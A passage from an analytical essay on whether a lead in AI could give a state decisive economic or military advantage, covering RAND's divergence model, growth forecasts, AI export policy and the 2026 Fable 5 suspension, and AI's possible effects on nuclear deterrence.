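In Sytsma's flywheel example, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The product of β and ρ is 0.81 and the product of the λs is 0.04, so the gaps widen. In his example where AI progress stalls, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The products are then 0.005 and 0.0625, so the follower catches up.

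The third way depends on scarce hardware. The leader uses its higher income to buy more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI, learn from that deployment and earn more. A hardware shortage can therefore help the richer side even though it slows both.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, choosing the parameters at random from wide ranges. The table gives the results after 20 years if investment responds quickly to new opportunities. A hundredfold income gap would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

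| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly affects whether the gap closes, but it makes an extreme gap within 20 years more likely. If investment responds slowly, the gap reaches a hundredfold in 38.8% of runs with a three-month head start and in 58.4% with a 24-month head start. In the runs that diverge but stay below that level, the leader ends up only about 30% richer on average. RAND's definition of a decisive economic advantage includes all of these gaps, even the quite small ones.

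Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had self-reinforcing AI progress. Most of the others relied on hardware. Only two relied on the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a hundredfold gap as about ten years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it.

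### What the follower can do in the model

Sytsma also tested policies that the follower adopts once the leader is five times as rich. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and the supplies needed to build more infrastructure. Under "ecosystem containment", it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries, for instance through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

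| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap under self-reinforcing progress, it still delayed the gap by an average of 1.3 years. If the follower acted much earlier, denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of these cases. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully.

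The poor results against self-reinforcing progress are partly due to how he represents the policies. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, but λx can be as high as 0.5, so in most of these runs the gap inevitably remained self-reinforcing. A follower that could cut off most of the leader's chips might do better. The high success rates in the last column come from only about 80 runs.

### Why the shares are not probabilities

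In RAND's model, a three-month lead produced a hundredfold income gap in 46% of runs, but that share depends on the range Sytsma chose for λx and is not the probability of such a gap in reality. He gave every value between −0.30 and 0.50 an equal chance, so about five in eight runs had self-reinforcing AI progress, which in his model always widens the gap when hardware is plentiful.

This choice has a large effect on the result. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs were self-reinforcing, and roughly 78% of those reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the rest. If self-reinforcement had only a one in ten chance and everything else stayed the same, the overall share would be about 13% instead of 51%.

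The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a guess. Sytsma assumed that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the speed-up to itself. He had no historical evidence for β and ρ, which drive the flywheel, so he used the full range from zero to one. He presents the results as a way to study mechanisms, not as forecasts.

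Some evidence suggests that AI research could reinforce itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of r, which compares the growth of research effort with the rate at which new ideas become harder to find. If r is above 1 after AI takes over all AI research, progress speeds up. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with much uncertainty. Productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it. But r and λx measure different things. If both blocs automate their research at about the same time, progress could accelerate in both without widening the gap between them.

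The model also leaves out third countries and alliances. It keeps its parameters fixed for 20 years, although a follower might copy more as the gap grew, because there would be more to copy.

### Why many economists expect much slower growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) reports a survey of five groups of people about the American economy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped to run the survey between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents included 69 leading economists and 52 experts from AI companies and policy research. The median respondent in each group expected substantial AI progress by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts. The median AI expert, like the median economist, therefore did not predict explosive growth.

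The economist Daron Acemoglu expects even less, estimating that AI will raise total factor productivity (output from the same labour and capital) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, according to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). He thinks the true figure is below 0.53%, because many jobs depend on context and have no clear measure of success that an AI could learn from. By contrast, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites a scenario by Korinek and Suh in which full automation over 20 years raises growth to 18% a year, and Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30% by the end of this decade. Binder objects that the low estimates assume AI will stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023. That criticism is fair, given how much AI has improved since, but firms do not reorganise just because models get better.

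Bottlenecks are a more general reason for doubt. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a set of tasks that all have to be done, so the slowest tasks limit total output. If AI and robots do nine tenths of the work instantly and people still do the last tenth at their old speed, output can grow at most tenfold. In their model, fitted to American data from the past 70 years, growth speeds up, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They warn that their numbers are preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks businesses had automated.

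Binder accepts that bottlenecks exist but doubts that they would limit growth soon. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have learned the last task by then. Jones and Tonetti's model instead extrapolates from the pace at which past machines took over tasks. They therefore disagree mostly about how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks and how easily people can switch to them. Even if a bottleneck eventually stopped growth, a tenfold increase would be more than enough to upset the balance between states.

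Some theoretical work suggests that much faster growth is possible. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which explosive growth can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), data and capital each produce only limited growth alone, but together they can produce runaway growth because each makes the other more useful. These models show that explosive growth is consistent with ordinary economic assumptions, but not that AI will automate work fast enough to cause it.

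### From output to leverage and arms

A much larger economy gives a state more to offer or withhold, such as loans, cheap machines and access to its customers. Davidson expects the leader to bargain well because it could do without trade more easily than its partners. But a rival that can feed itself and make its own essential goods may accept slower growth rather than give up a territory or change its government. Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leader can force others to obey.

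Binder argues that an automated economy could also outproduce any rival in weapons, from artillery shells to drones, without defence workers and with ever fewer soldiers. If output doubles every year, he notes, a two-year head start means four times the production. Under Lanchester's square law, a fourfold advantage in numbers would offset a 16-fold disadvantage in quality. At the same growth rate, a lead of four to nine months would bring a numerical advantage of 1.3 to 1.7 times, which would offset only about a 1.6-fold to 2.8-fold disadvantage in quality.

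A larger economy brings better weapons only if it is larger because of better technology, or if the state spends the extra money on research. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the idea that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. The figure may come from the roughly 30 years that economies have recently taken to double. But American output is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, and American weapons are not 90 years ahead of British ones.

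Several things would delay turning output into weapons. The economy would probably take four to five years to double for the first time, and much of the new output would be machines, metal and power rather than anything an army could use. Weapons would still need explosives, testing and trained units. The government would also have to tax or buy what private companies made. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, because most of the world's workers and factories are there. If American AI ran factories in Germany, for example, the German government could tax them and decide what they exported.

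The leader would also have to choose between growing and arming. If output doubles every year when the leader reinvests all of it, a leader that uses a factory to make missiles this year can't use it to help build two missile factories by next year. A state that wanted the largest possible arsenal in five years would therefore make few weapons at first. Its rivals could see the new factories going up, and would have those years to arm themselves or try to stop the leader while it was still weakly defended.

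## Selling AI services to other countries

A state with the best AI can also put it to work in other countries' factories. Companies there already have machines and workers, and an American AI company could earn a lot by helping them produce more. But such sales could help other countries catch up. They could also leave customers dependent on a service that the seller, or its government, can switch off.

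### An American model in a German factory

Davidson expects very large gains from selling AI services abroad, because AI is most useful in combination with labour, machines and materials. In his example for Forethought, German workers follow instructions from American AI to build new technology, such as robots, in their existing factories. He therefore expects most manufacturing to take place abroad. The robots would then build the next generation there, so production would stay abroad.

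Suppose a German company buys this service. The table shows who supplies what, and what the company would have left if the service stopped.

| What production needs | Who supplies it | If the seller withdraws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI model | The American company, from its data centres | Gone within hours |
| Data on machines and methods | Mostly the German company | Kept, though the seller may have learned from it |
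| Factory and workers | The German company | Kept |
| Finished robots | The German factory | Kept, minus any software that runs in the seller's data centres |
| Knowledge of how to build the robots | The AI and the German engineers | Kept if the engineers understood and recorded it |

The last row depends on how the company uses the AI. Engineers who only followed the AI's instructions might be unable to fix a fault once the AI was gone. If they had asked it for full drawings, test results and explanations, they could carry on without it.

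Customers can also use a model's answers to train their own model, a technique known as distillation. Competitors can sometimes learn enough from an announcement alone. Davidson thinks OpenAI's 2024 announcement of its o1 model, which included a chart showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, made similar models much easier to build.

### Who keeps the gains

The American company earns a fee, and the German company keeps the rest of the extra income. Davidson argues that a single American seller could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains. The German company might keep most of the gains if several companies competed to sell similar AI.

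The table uses invented numbers to show how this split could change the balance between countries. The seller's country starts with a yearly income of 300, the customer's with 100 and a rival's with 300. The trade adds 100 in total.

| Case | Seller's income | Customer's income | Seller compared with customer | Seller compared with rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sale | 300 | 100 | 3.0 times | 1.0 times |
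| Seller keeps 20% of the gains | 320 | 180 | 1.8 times | 1.07 times |
| Seller keeps 80% of the gains | 380 | 120 | 3.2 times | 1.27 times |
| Rival sells instead and keeps 20% | 300 | 180 | 1.7 times | 0.94 times |

The seller starts with three quarters of the two countries' combined income, so it has to keep more than three quarters of the gains to extend its lead. If it keeps 20%, it becomes richer but loses much of its lead over the customer, and even if it keeps 80%, its lead hardly grows. A large economy that sells to small ones can therefore take most of the gains while its lead over them shrinks.

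The seller gains on its rival in both cases, and refusing to sell may only give that rival the business. Davidson similarly argues that a ban on American companies selling AI services abroad would greatly reduce their revenue and might send their customers to Chinese competitors.

A low price can strengthen a threat by the seller's government to end the trade. If the seller keeps 20% of the gains from the trade, ending it costs the customer 44% of its income and the seller only 6%. If the seller keeps 80%, the customer loses 17% and the seller 21%. The economist Albert Hirschman described how Germany used trade this way in the 1930s, when it bought farm products from south-eastern Europe on generous terms and made the region dependent on its market.

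In the long run, the result also depends on how the seller uses its profits. Davidson asks whether American companies could eventually buy most of the world's factories and machines, and so own both the AI and the equipment it directs. Other governments could block such purchases if they noticed in time how valuable the factories were becoming.

### Whether copied technology would be obsolete

Kokotajlo agrees that American companies would produce and sell abroad, but he doubts that their customers could catch up by copying. Human engineers need months or years to take a product apart, understand it and make their own version. If AI had sped up the leader's progress 100-fold, the leader would have made decades' worth of progress by then, and the copy would probably be obsolete.

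Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying a product should be easier than inventing it. Kokotajlo was assuming that the copiers would have much weaker AI, perhaps Chinese models six months behind. Davidson accepted that copying with those models might be too slow during an intelligence explosion, but argued that competing American companies might sell German engineers AI good enough to copy American products. A single American AI company that also made those products would have a strong reason to prevent the copying, and could instruct its AI not to help.

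How much a delay matters depends on how fast products improve. If robots became twice as good every year, a company that copied them a year late would have robots half as good as the newest ones, and its copies might still be worth building. If robots became twice as good every month, the same delay would make its copies about 4,000 times worse than the newest ones.

Kokotajlo expects the industrial explosion to overlap with the intelligence explosion. Before others had comparable AI, the leader could then have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity, enough to cut off trade and outgrow everyone else. That would require factories to multiply within months. Binder estimates that energy output would take four to five years to double for the first time, which makes such fast growth unlikely early on. Copied machines would therefore probably stay useful for longer than copied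 software.

### The case for a permanent periphery

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Anton Leicht argues that most countries will never have frontier AI and should worry more about it than Americans do. He assumes that AI keeps improving and that American developers receive most of the gains. Other countries would face its harms anyway, since criminals anywhere can use AI and their exporters would have to compete with cheaper goods made with it. These countries might still grow, but so much more slowly than the United States that they would have little to bargain with.

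Leicht thinks American companies and officials have reasons to restrict foreign access, because they worry about distillation and misuse and may not have enough computing power for everyone. A delay of a few months in getting access would matter most where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading or hacking, since a bank's model isn't good enough to defend it if the attacker has a better one.

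Leicht also warns against trying to be self-sufficient. If a government makes its companies use worse domestic AI, their products become more expensive, and it then has to protect those companies from foreign competition too. He would prefer that countries offer sites, electricity or money for American data centres in exchange for access to the models that run there. They could also specialise in what AI companies will still need, such as chipmaking equipment or factories that can build robots. He has estimated that a group of allied democracies could build its own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years, but he doubts that their finance ministries would pay.

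The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* is more optimistic about countries without frontier developers. It argues that deploying AI is fairly independent of developing it, so the United States and China will not necessarily gain most. It cites a Microsoft report that ranked countries by the share of people who used generative AI in late 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, and the United States was 24th. This weakens Leicht's argument about income but not the one about dependence, because a country that uses foreign AI in every office has more to lose if the service stops.

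Poorer countries may gain little even if they can buy the best models. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer would save $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but lose $48,000 a year in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. The essay's central scenario assumes that frontier economies automate fully over 15 years and that developing countries follow ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing countries is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This estimate depends heavily on full automation, including of physical work, but low wages would also slow partial automation.

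### When customers have lost access

Companies restricted foreign customers before governments became involved. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners in China from using its services, wherever those companies operated. The same month, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit from some cloud and AI services after reports that the unit had used Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

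In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos only to selected organisations. Leicht writes that the initial list included no foreign companies or governments, although Britain's AISI tested the model that month. When Anthropic wanted to expand the list, US officials objected, citing security and limited computing power. By late May, a few American companies had a two-month head start. An executive order then gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release.

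The largest withdrawal began on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government ordered the company to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all users that day.

Anthropic believed that the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. It said that the method revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). However, RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) reported that Fable would now pass some routine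 tasks, including coding and debugging, to the older Opus 4.8.

The order shows that the US government can cut off foreign users within hours, even in allied countries. It is much weaker evidence that a cut-off can coerce another state, because the government did not publicly demand anything from foreign governments. The damage was also limited, since customers could still use Opus 4.8 or other companies' models.

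Such orders may also make customers turn to other suppliers. Jeremy Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who could not understand why the administration wanted to export advanced chips to China but bar Britain from the best American models.

### American export policy in late 2026

The US government wants other countries to use American AI but wants to keep the most advanced chips from helping Chinese developers. Its main sales effort is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025. The Commerce Department recently replaced "AI" in the name with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", although the program sells ordinary AI products.

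Companies apply in groups that each offer a full package of hardware, data, models, security and applications. They had submitted 78 applications by July 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the department chose 33 groups, and American diplomats will offer their packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). These groups get faster export reviews and help with government financing. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that being chosen does not bring a contract.

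The first packages came 16 months after Trump's order, longer than recent estimates of the American lead. Companies could sell abroad without the program in the meantime, so it is unclear what the program adds. In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use it to pursue national goals rather than approve deals that companies would make anyway.

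The government also tightened its chip controls with a rule that took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters also need licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of chips being diverted. American-owned companies there are exempt if they report certain information. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose easier access to American technology. The rule is a clearer case of leverage than the June order, because the United States is using other countries' need for chips to change how they deal with China.

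A deal with Qatar shows what a favoured customer can get. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the department will allow exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar. Qatar must control who uses the chips, on site and remotely.

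Selling chips gives away more control than selling access to a model. If relations broke down, the United States could stop new deliveries, but Qatar's company would keep the chips it had already received. American operators could refuse to serve Qatari customers from the data centres they run, although Qatar could seize the buildings.

### Substitutes and bottlenecks

How much a seller can charge or threaten depends on the customer's next-best option. Suppose a customer would gain 100 from the best American model, before paying the seller's fee, and 70 from an open-weight model, after paying for the computers to run it. The American company can charge at most 30, because a higher fee would leave the customer better off with the open-weight model. If the customer would gain only 10 from the open-weight model, the company could charge up to 90.

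A good substitute also weakens the threat of a cut-off. Suppose a customer keeps 80 of the gains from American AI. It loses only 10 by switching to an open model worth 70, but 70 if the open model is worth 10. AISI estimated that open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on hacking in late 2026, and they were competitive on some other tasks. American leverage is therefore probably strongest for work where a few months' difference in AI matters most. Leicht expects this leverage to grow, because Chinese companies have less computing power and seem to be giving up publishing their models. Nobody can withdraw a model that a customer has already downloaded, but the customer needs chips to run it and may not get a better one later.

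Competition between American companies lowers prices but does not protect customers from the American government, which can give all the companies the same order. A customer that also has access to good Chinese or open models is much safer, although relying on a Chinese company could give Beijing similar power over the customer.

Some customers also have leverage over the seller. Davidson points out that ASML could refuse an American AI company's terms and wait six months to deal with a competitor. Kokotajlo thinks a company with superintelligence could get around such a refusal by hiring ASML's staff, buying from its suppliers or stealing its data. If he is right, controlling a bottleneck protects a country only until the leader can build a replacement.

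Sales are most likely to make countries more equal if sellers compete, customers can copy what they buy, and good substitutes exist outside the leader's control. Sales give the leader the most leverage if one country controls the best models, those models improve faster than others can copy them, and customers have built their work around them. Even a customer with a good substitute needs time to switch. The Pentagon needed months to replace Claude, while Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable on the day of the order.

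## Nuclear deterrence as a limit

A state that leads in AI may be able to cut off its customers, but some countries, such as nuclear-armed North Korea and Russia, are much harder to coerce. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet they have rarely made it do anything it strongly opposes. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States can't dictate to Russia either.

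Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made these comparisons in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argue that nuclear deterrence will probably survive advances in AI. If they are right, even a large AI lead won't let whoever holds it dictate to the major powers. Otherwise, it could bring something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

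### Why a few surviving weapons can be enough

A counterforce strike is an attempt to destroy a state's nuclear weapons before it can use them, removing its second-strike capability (its ability to retaliate after being attacked). Even a strike that destroyed 99% of China's roughly 620 warheads would leave about six, which could kill millions of people if they reached large cities. The strike has to be almost perfect because the defender needs only a few surviving warheads to retaliate.

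Winter-Levy says that when both sides have survivable nuclear weapons, the outcome of a dispute depends less on which side is stronger than on which cares more and will run a greater risk of nuclear war. A government that could lose its territory or be overthrown will risk a great deal. Its opponent usually wants to keep its own cities more than it wants the concession. The stronger state can still win disputes over things that matter less to the weaker one.

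Specialists disagree about the value of destroying most of an enemy's nuclear weapons. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think it makes little difference unless almost none survive. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", the view that losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. If that is right, AI could change a crisis without finding every weapon, because a state that expects to lose only two cities can make more believable threats, although its leader would still have to want something enough to accept that loss.

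### Today's arsenals and how they survive

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles. About 4,012 were deployed with missiles or aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 of those were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. The table uses SIPRI's estimates, some of them as reported by The News, a Pakistani newspaper.

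| State | Warheads in stockpile | Main ways of delivering them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, aircraft |
| United States | 3,700 | Silos, submarines, aircraft |
| China | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, some aircraft |
| France | 290 | Submarines, aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
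| Pakistan | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles |

Submarines are the hardest of these to find. A large one can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single surviving submarine could ruin an otherwise successful attack. Britain relies on submarines alone and always keeps at least one on patrol. Most countries keep only some of their submarines at sea in peacetime, and those in port are easy targets.

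Mobile launchers are trucks that carry missiles and can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. Russia and China normally keep theirs in garrisons and send them out when tensions rise. Silos can't move, but their thick walls force an attacker to hit each one almost directly. China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia, and the Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields.

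A state can also avoid losing its silo missiles by firing them before the enemy's warheads land, a policy called launch on warning. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, satellites have to detect the launch, radars have to confirm it, and a leader has to decide and get the order to the crews. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* finds that the United States has historically preferred to wait until warheads explode before firing its land-based missiles. Russia and China appear to be moving towards launch on warning.

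### The case that AI won't end deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker could destroy all the weapons, stop the order to fire them, or shoot down whatever the other side launched. They think AI could help with each but doubt that it could do any of them reliably enough.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors and noticing patterns that people would miss. But the ocean is enormous, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other. An attacker would need huge numbers of underwater drones or sensors, some of them in waters where the other side could sabotage them. The defender could also jam sensors or use decoys that sound like submarines. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where they are easier to protect. Winter-Levy cites a study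 by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

The Cold War is a partial counterexample. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, Winter-Levy says, the United States could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

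AI looks better suited to finding mobile launchers. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training the AI. Better software could greatly reduce the area an attacker had to search, and therefore the number of warheads it needed. But the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys, drive its launchers faster or disable satellites in a crisis. Most of these countermeasures don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

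Attacks on command systems might benefit most from AI, because much of the work could be hacking. However, states protect these networks heavily and can send the same order in several ways. American nuclear command uses more than 150 separate systems. If the target state discovered an attacker testing tools on its real network, it might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack.

Even cutting off a government from its nuclear forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell commanders what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. Russia's Perimeter system can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership no longer responds. Winter-Levy thinks hacking would mainly give the attacker time to carry out the rest of the attack.

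Missile defence has to identify and hit warheads in space within half an hour. AI could predict the warheads' paths and help distinguish them from decoys, but it would need reliable data on the decoys, which the other side would hide or falsify. Decoys are also usually cheaper than interceptors. A state facing a perfect missile defence could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as with the nuclear-powered underwater drone that Russia is developing.

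Missile defence is also expensive. Winter-Levy mentions a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) gives an estimate of $1.2 trillion for Golden Dome, the system the Trump administration plans to build.

The present American system has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage 11 warheads. Assuming that the interceptors fail independently, it would have about a 96% chance of stopping each warhead, but only about a 63% chance of stopping all 11. A single submarine could launch many more than 11 warheads.

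Most of this case is convincing as long as the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid AI progress could open a dangerous window before the defender responds, though they expect testing, training and political caution to slow the attacker too. Lalwani asks what a president would do if an AI system reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe the report, and couldn't test it by attacking a few of the weapons first.

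### Finding ten submarines

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the attacker's chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per submarine, it is about 90%. To be 99% sure of finding all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance of finding each.

Real failures may not be independent. If the attacker uses the same satellites and software to find all ten submarines, one hidden flaw or one good trick could make the attacker miss them all. The last row of the table assumes a 10% chance of such a failure, which is an invented number, like all the others here.

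| Chance of finding each submarine | All ten found | At least one missed | All ten missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95%, independent | 60% | 40% | Almost zero |
| 99%, independent | 90% | 10% | Almost zero |
| 99% if the system works, but a 10% chance that it fails completely | 81% | 19% | 10% |

In the last row, the attacker has an 89% chance of finding any particular submarine. If it had the same detection rate but its failures were independent, it would find all ten only about 32% of the time. Shared failures therefore make finding all ten more likely, but they also make missing all ten far more likely. An attacker with good missile defences might accept a small chance of missing one submarine, but it could not cope with missing all ten.

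The attacker also can't know these percentages with much confidence. Exercises against its own submarines would not reveal a trick that the other side had kept secret. Even after finding the submarines, the attacker has to destroy them, along with the silos and mobile launchers, at almost the same time.

A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier because fewer submarines would be at sea. If only three were out and the attacker had a 95% chance of finding each one, it would have about an 86% chance of finding all three. A government that fears an attack can therefore protect itself by sending more submarines to sea, if it has the crews and the boats are ready.

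### Pimpale's case that AI could make a first strike affordable

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts that a successful counterforce strike is nearly impossible today, but argues that the main obstacle is cost. He thinks AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford enough satellites and underwater drones to track submarines and mobile launchers, and enough interceptors to stop the few missiles that survived. He doesn't assume superintelligence or robot factories.

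His central idea is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Suppose a rival can build another missile for $1 million and the leader needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The leader then spends $10 for every dollar the rival spends, so the rival can build more missiles than the leader can afford to stop. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the leader spends only 10 cents for every dollar the rival spends.

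That example involves a hundredfold fall in price, though, not a tenfold one. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, so the two sides would spend equal amounts. The result also depends on how many interceptors the leader needs. If each missile carries three warheads and the leader fires four interceptors at each warhead, it needs 12 interceptors per missile. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1.2 million, slightly more than the missile.

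Combining missile defence with a first strike improves the leader's position. If the strike destroys 95% of the rival's missiles, the rival has to spend $20 million on 20 more missiles for one of them to survive. The leader could stop that one with the same $1.2 million of interceptors, although it would also have to pay for the weapons that destroyed the other 19. Pimpale therefore judges missile defence by whether it could handle a weakened second strike. He thinks a defence against an intact arsenal would probably still be implausible.

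His evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is weaker. He looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48% of their budgets on research and development and another 21 to 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of this work for free, the companies' total costs would fall by a factor of only about two to three. A tenfold cut would also require eliminating most of their production costs.

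Pimpale argues that production costs can also fall a lot, because engineering and paperwork often make up much of a part's price. One satellite component can cost more than $100,000, although its materials may cost only a few thousand dollars. Military products carry extra security and documentation costs, which AI could reduce. But according to the longer essay, making hundreds of thousands of reliable interceptors requires practical factory knowledge that AI may not be able to supply.

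Some of that essay's estimates imply much more than a tenfold saving. It suggests that about 100,000 interceptors in space might cost $20 billion, or $200,000 each. The total is one sixtieth of the estimate for Golden Dome, although the two systems would differ.

Pimpale also expects more accurate weapons to weaken the taboo on using nuclear weapons. An attacker could use smaller warheads against silos, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Pimpale considers that death toll to be within the range of wars that states are willing to start. But a leader would have to believe the low estimate before attacking, and would still risk their own country's cities if the plan failed.

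The rival could respond by building more missiles, negotiating a treaty or trying to slow the leader's AI. Pimpale thinks that building more would work at first but become too expensive if the leader's costs kept falling. A treaty would be hard to get because a leader that expects to become stronger has little reason to limit itself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani emphasize cheap countermeasures that don't require the rival to match the leader's spending. Their view is more persuasive for mobile launchers, which a state can hide under netting, than for submarines, which it can't replace quickly.

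### Years of construction against months of lead

Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. Missile defence alone would take three to five years to build. Recent American leads of roughly four to nine months are far shorter. If a state with a nine-month lead started a three-year programme today, its rival would have comparable AI for the last 27 months of construction.

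Recent nuclear programmes suggest that even these estimates may be optimistic. Kristensen and Korda report that America's next land-based missile, Sentinel, is at least four years late and will cost about 81% more than planned. Russia's Sarmat missile is more than eight years late, and most of its test launches have failed. AI might prevent some of these delays, but it would have to prevent most of them for Pimpale's schedule to hold.

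Some countermeasures take much less time. Pimpale thinks a rival could hide its launchers by building tunnels of metal mesh and fabric over remote roads in weeks or months. The leader could then look for other traces of the launchers, and the rival would have to build more elaborate tunnels. Each round costs the rival money and limits where its launchers can go, but the rival can deter an attack without winning every round, as long as the leader is unsure whether a strike would succeed.

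Better software is the main exception to this long timetable. Suppose a new AI model could find most mobile launchers in data that American satellites already collect. The United States would not need to build anything, and China might not realise that its launchers had become easier to find. Winter-Levy considers this more dangerous than a visible construction programme because the other side wouldn't know to respond. A six-month lead might then be enough to make the launchers temporarily vulnerable, though submarines and the lack of good missile defences would still be obstacles to a disarming strike.

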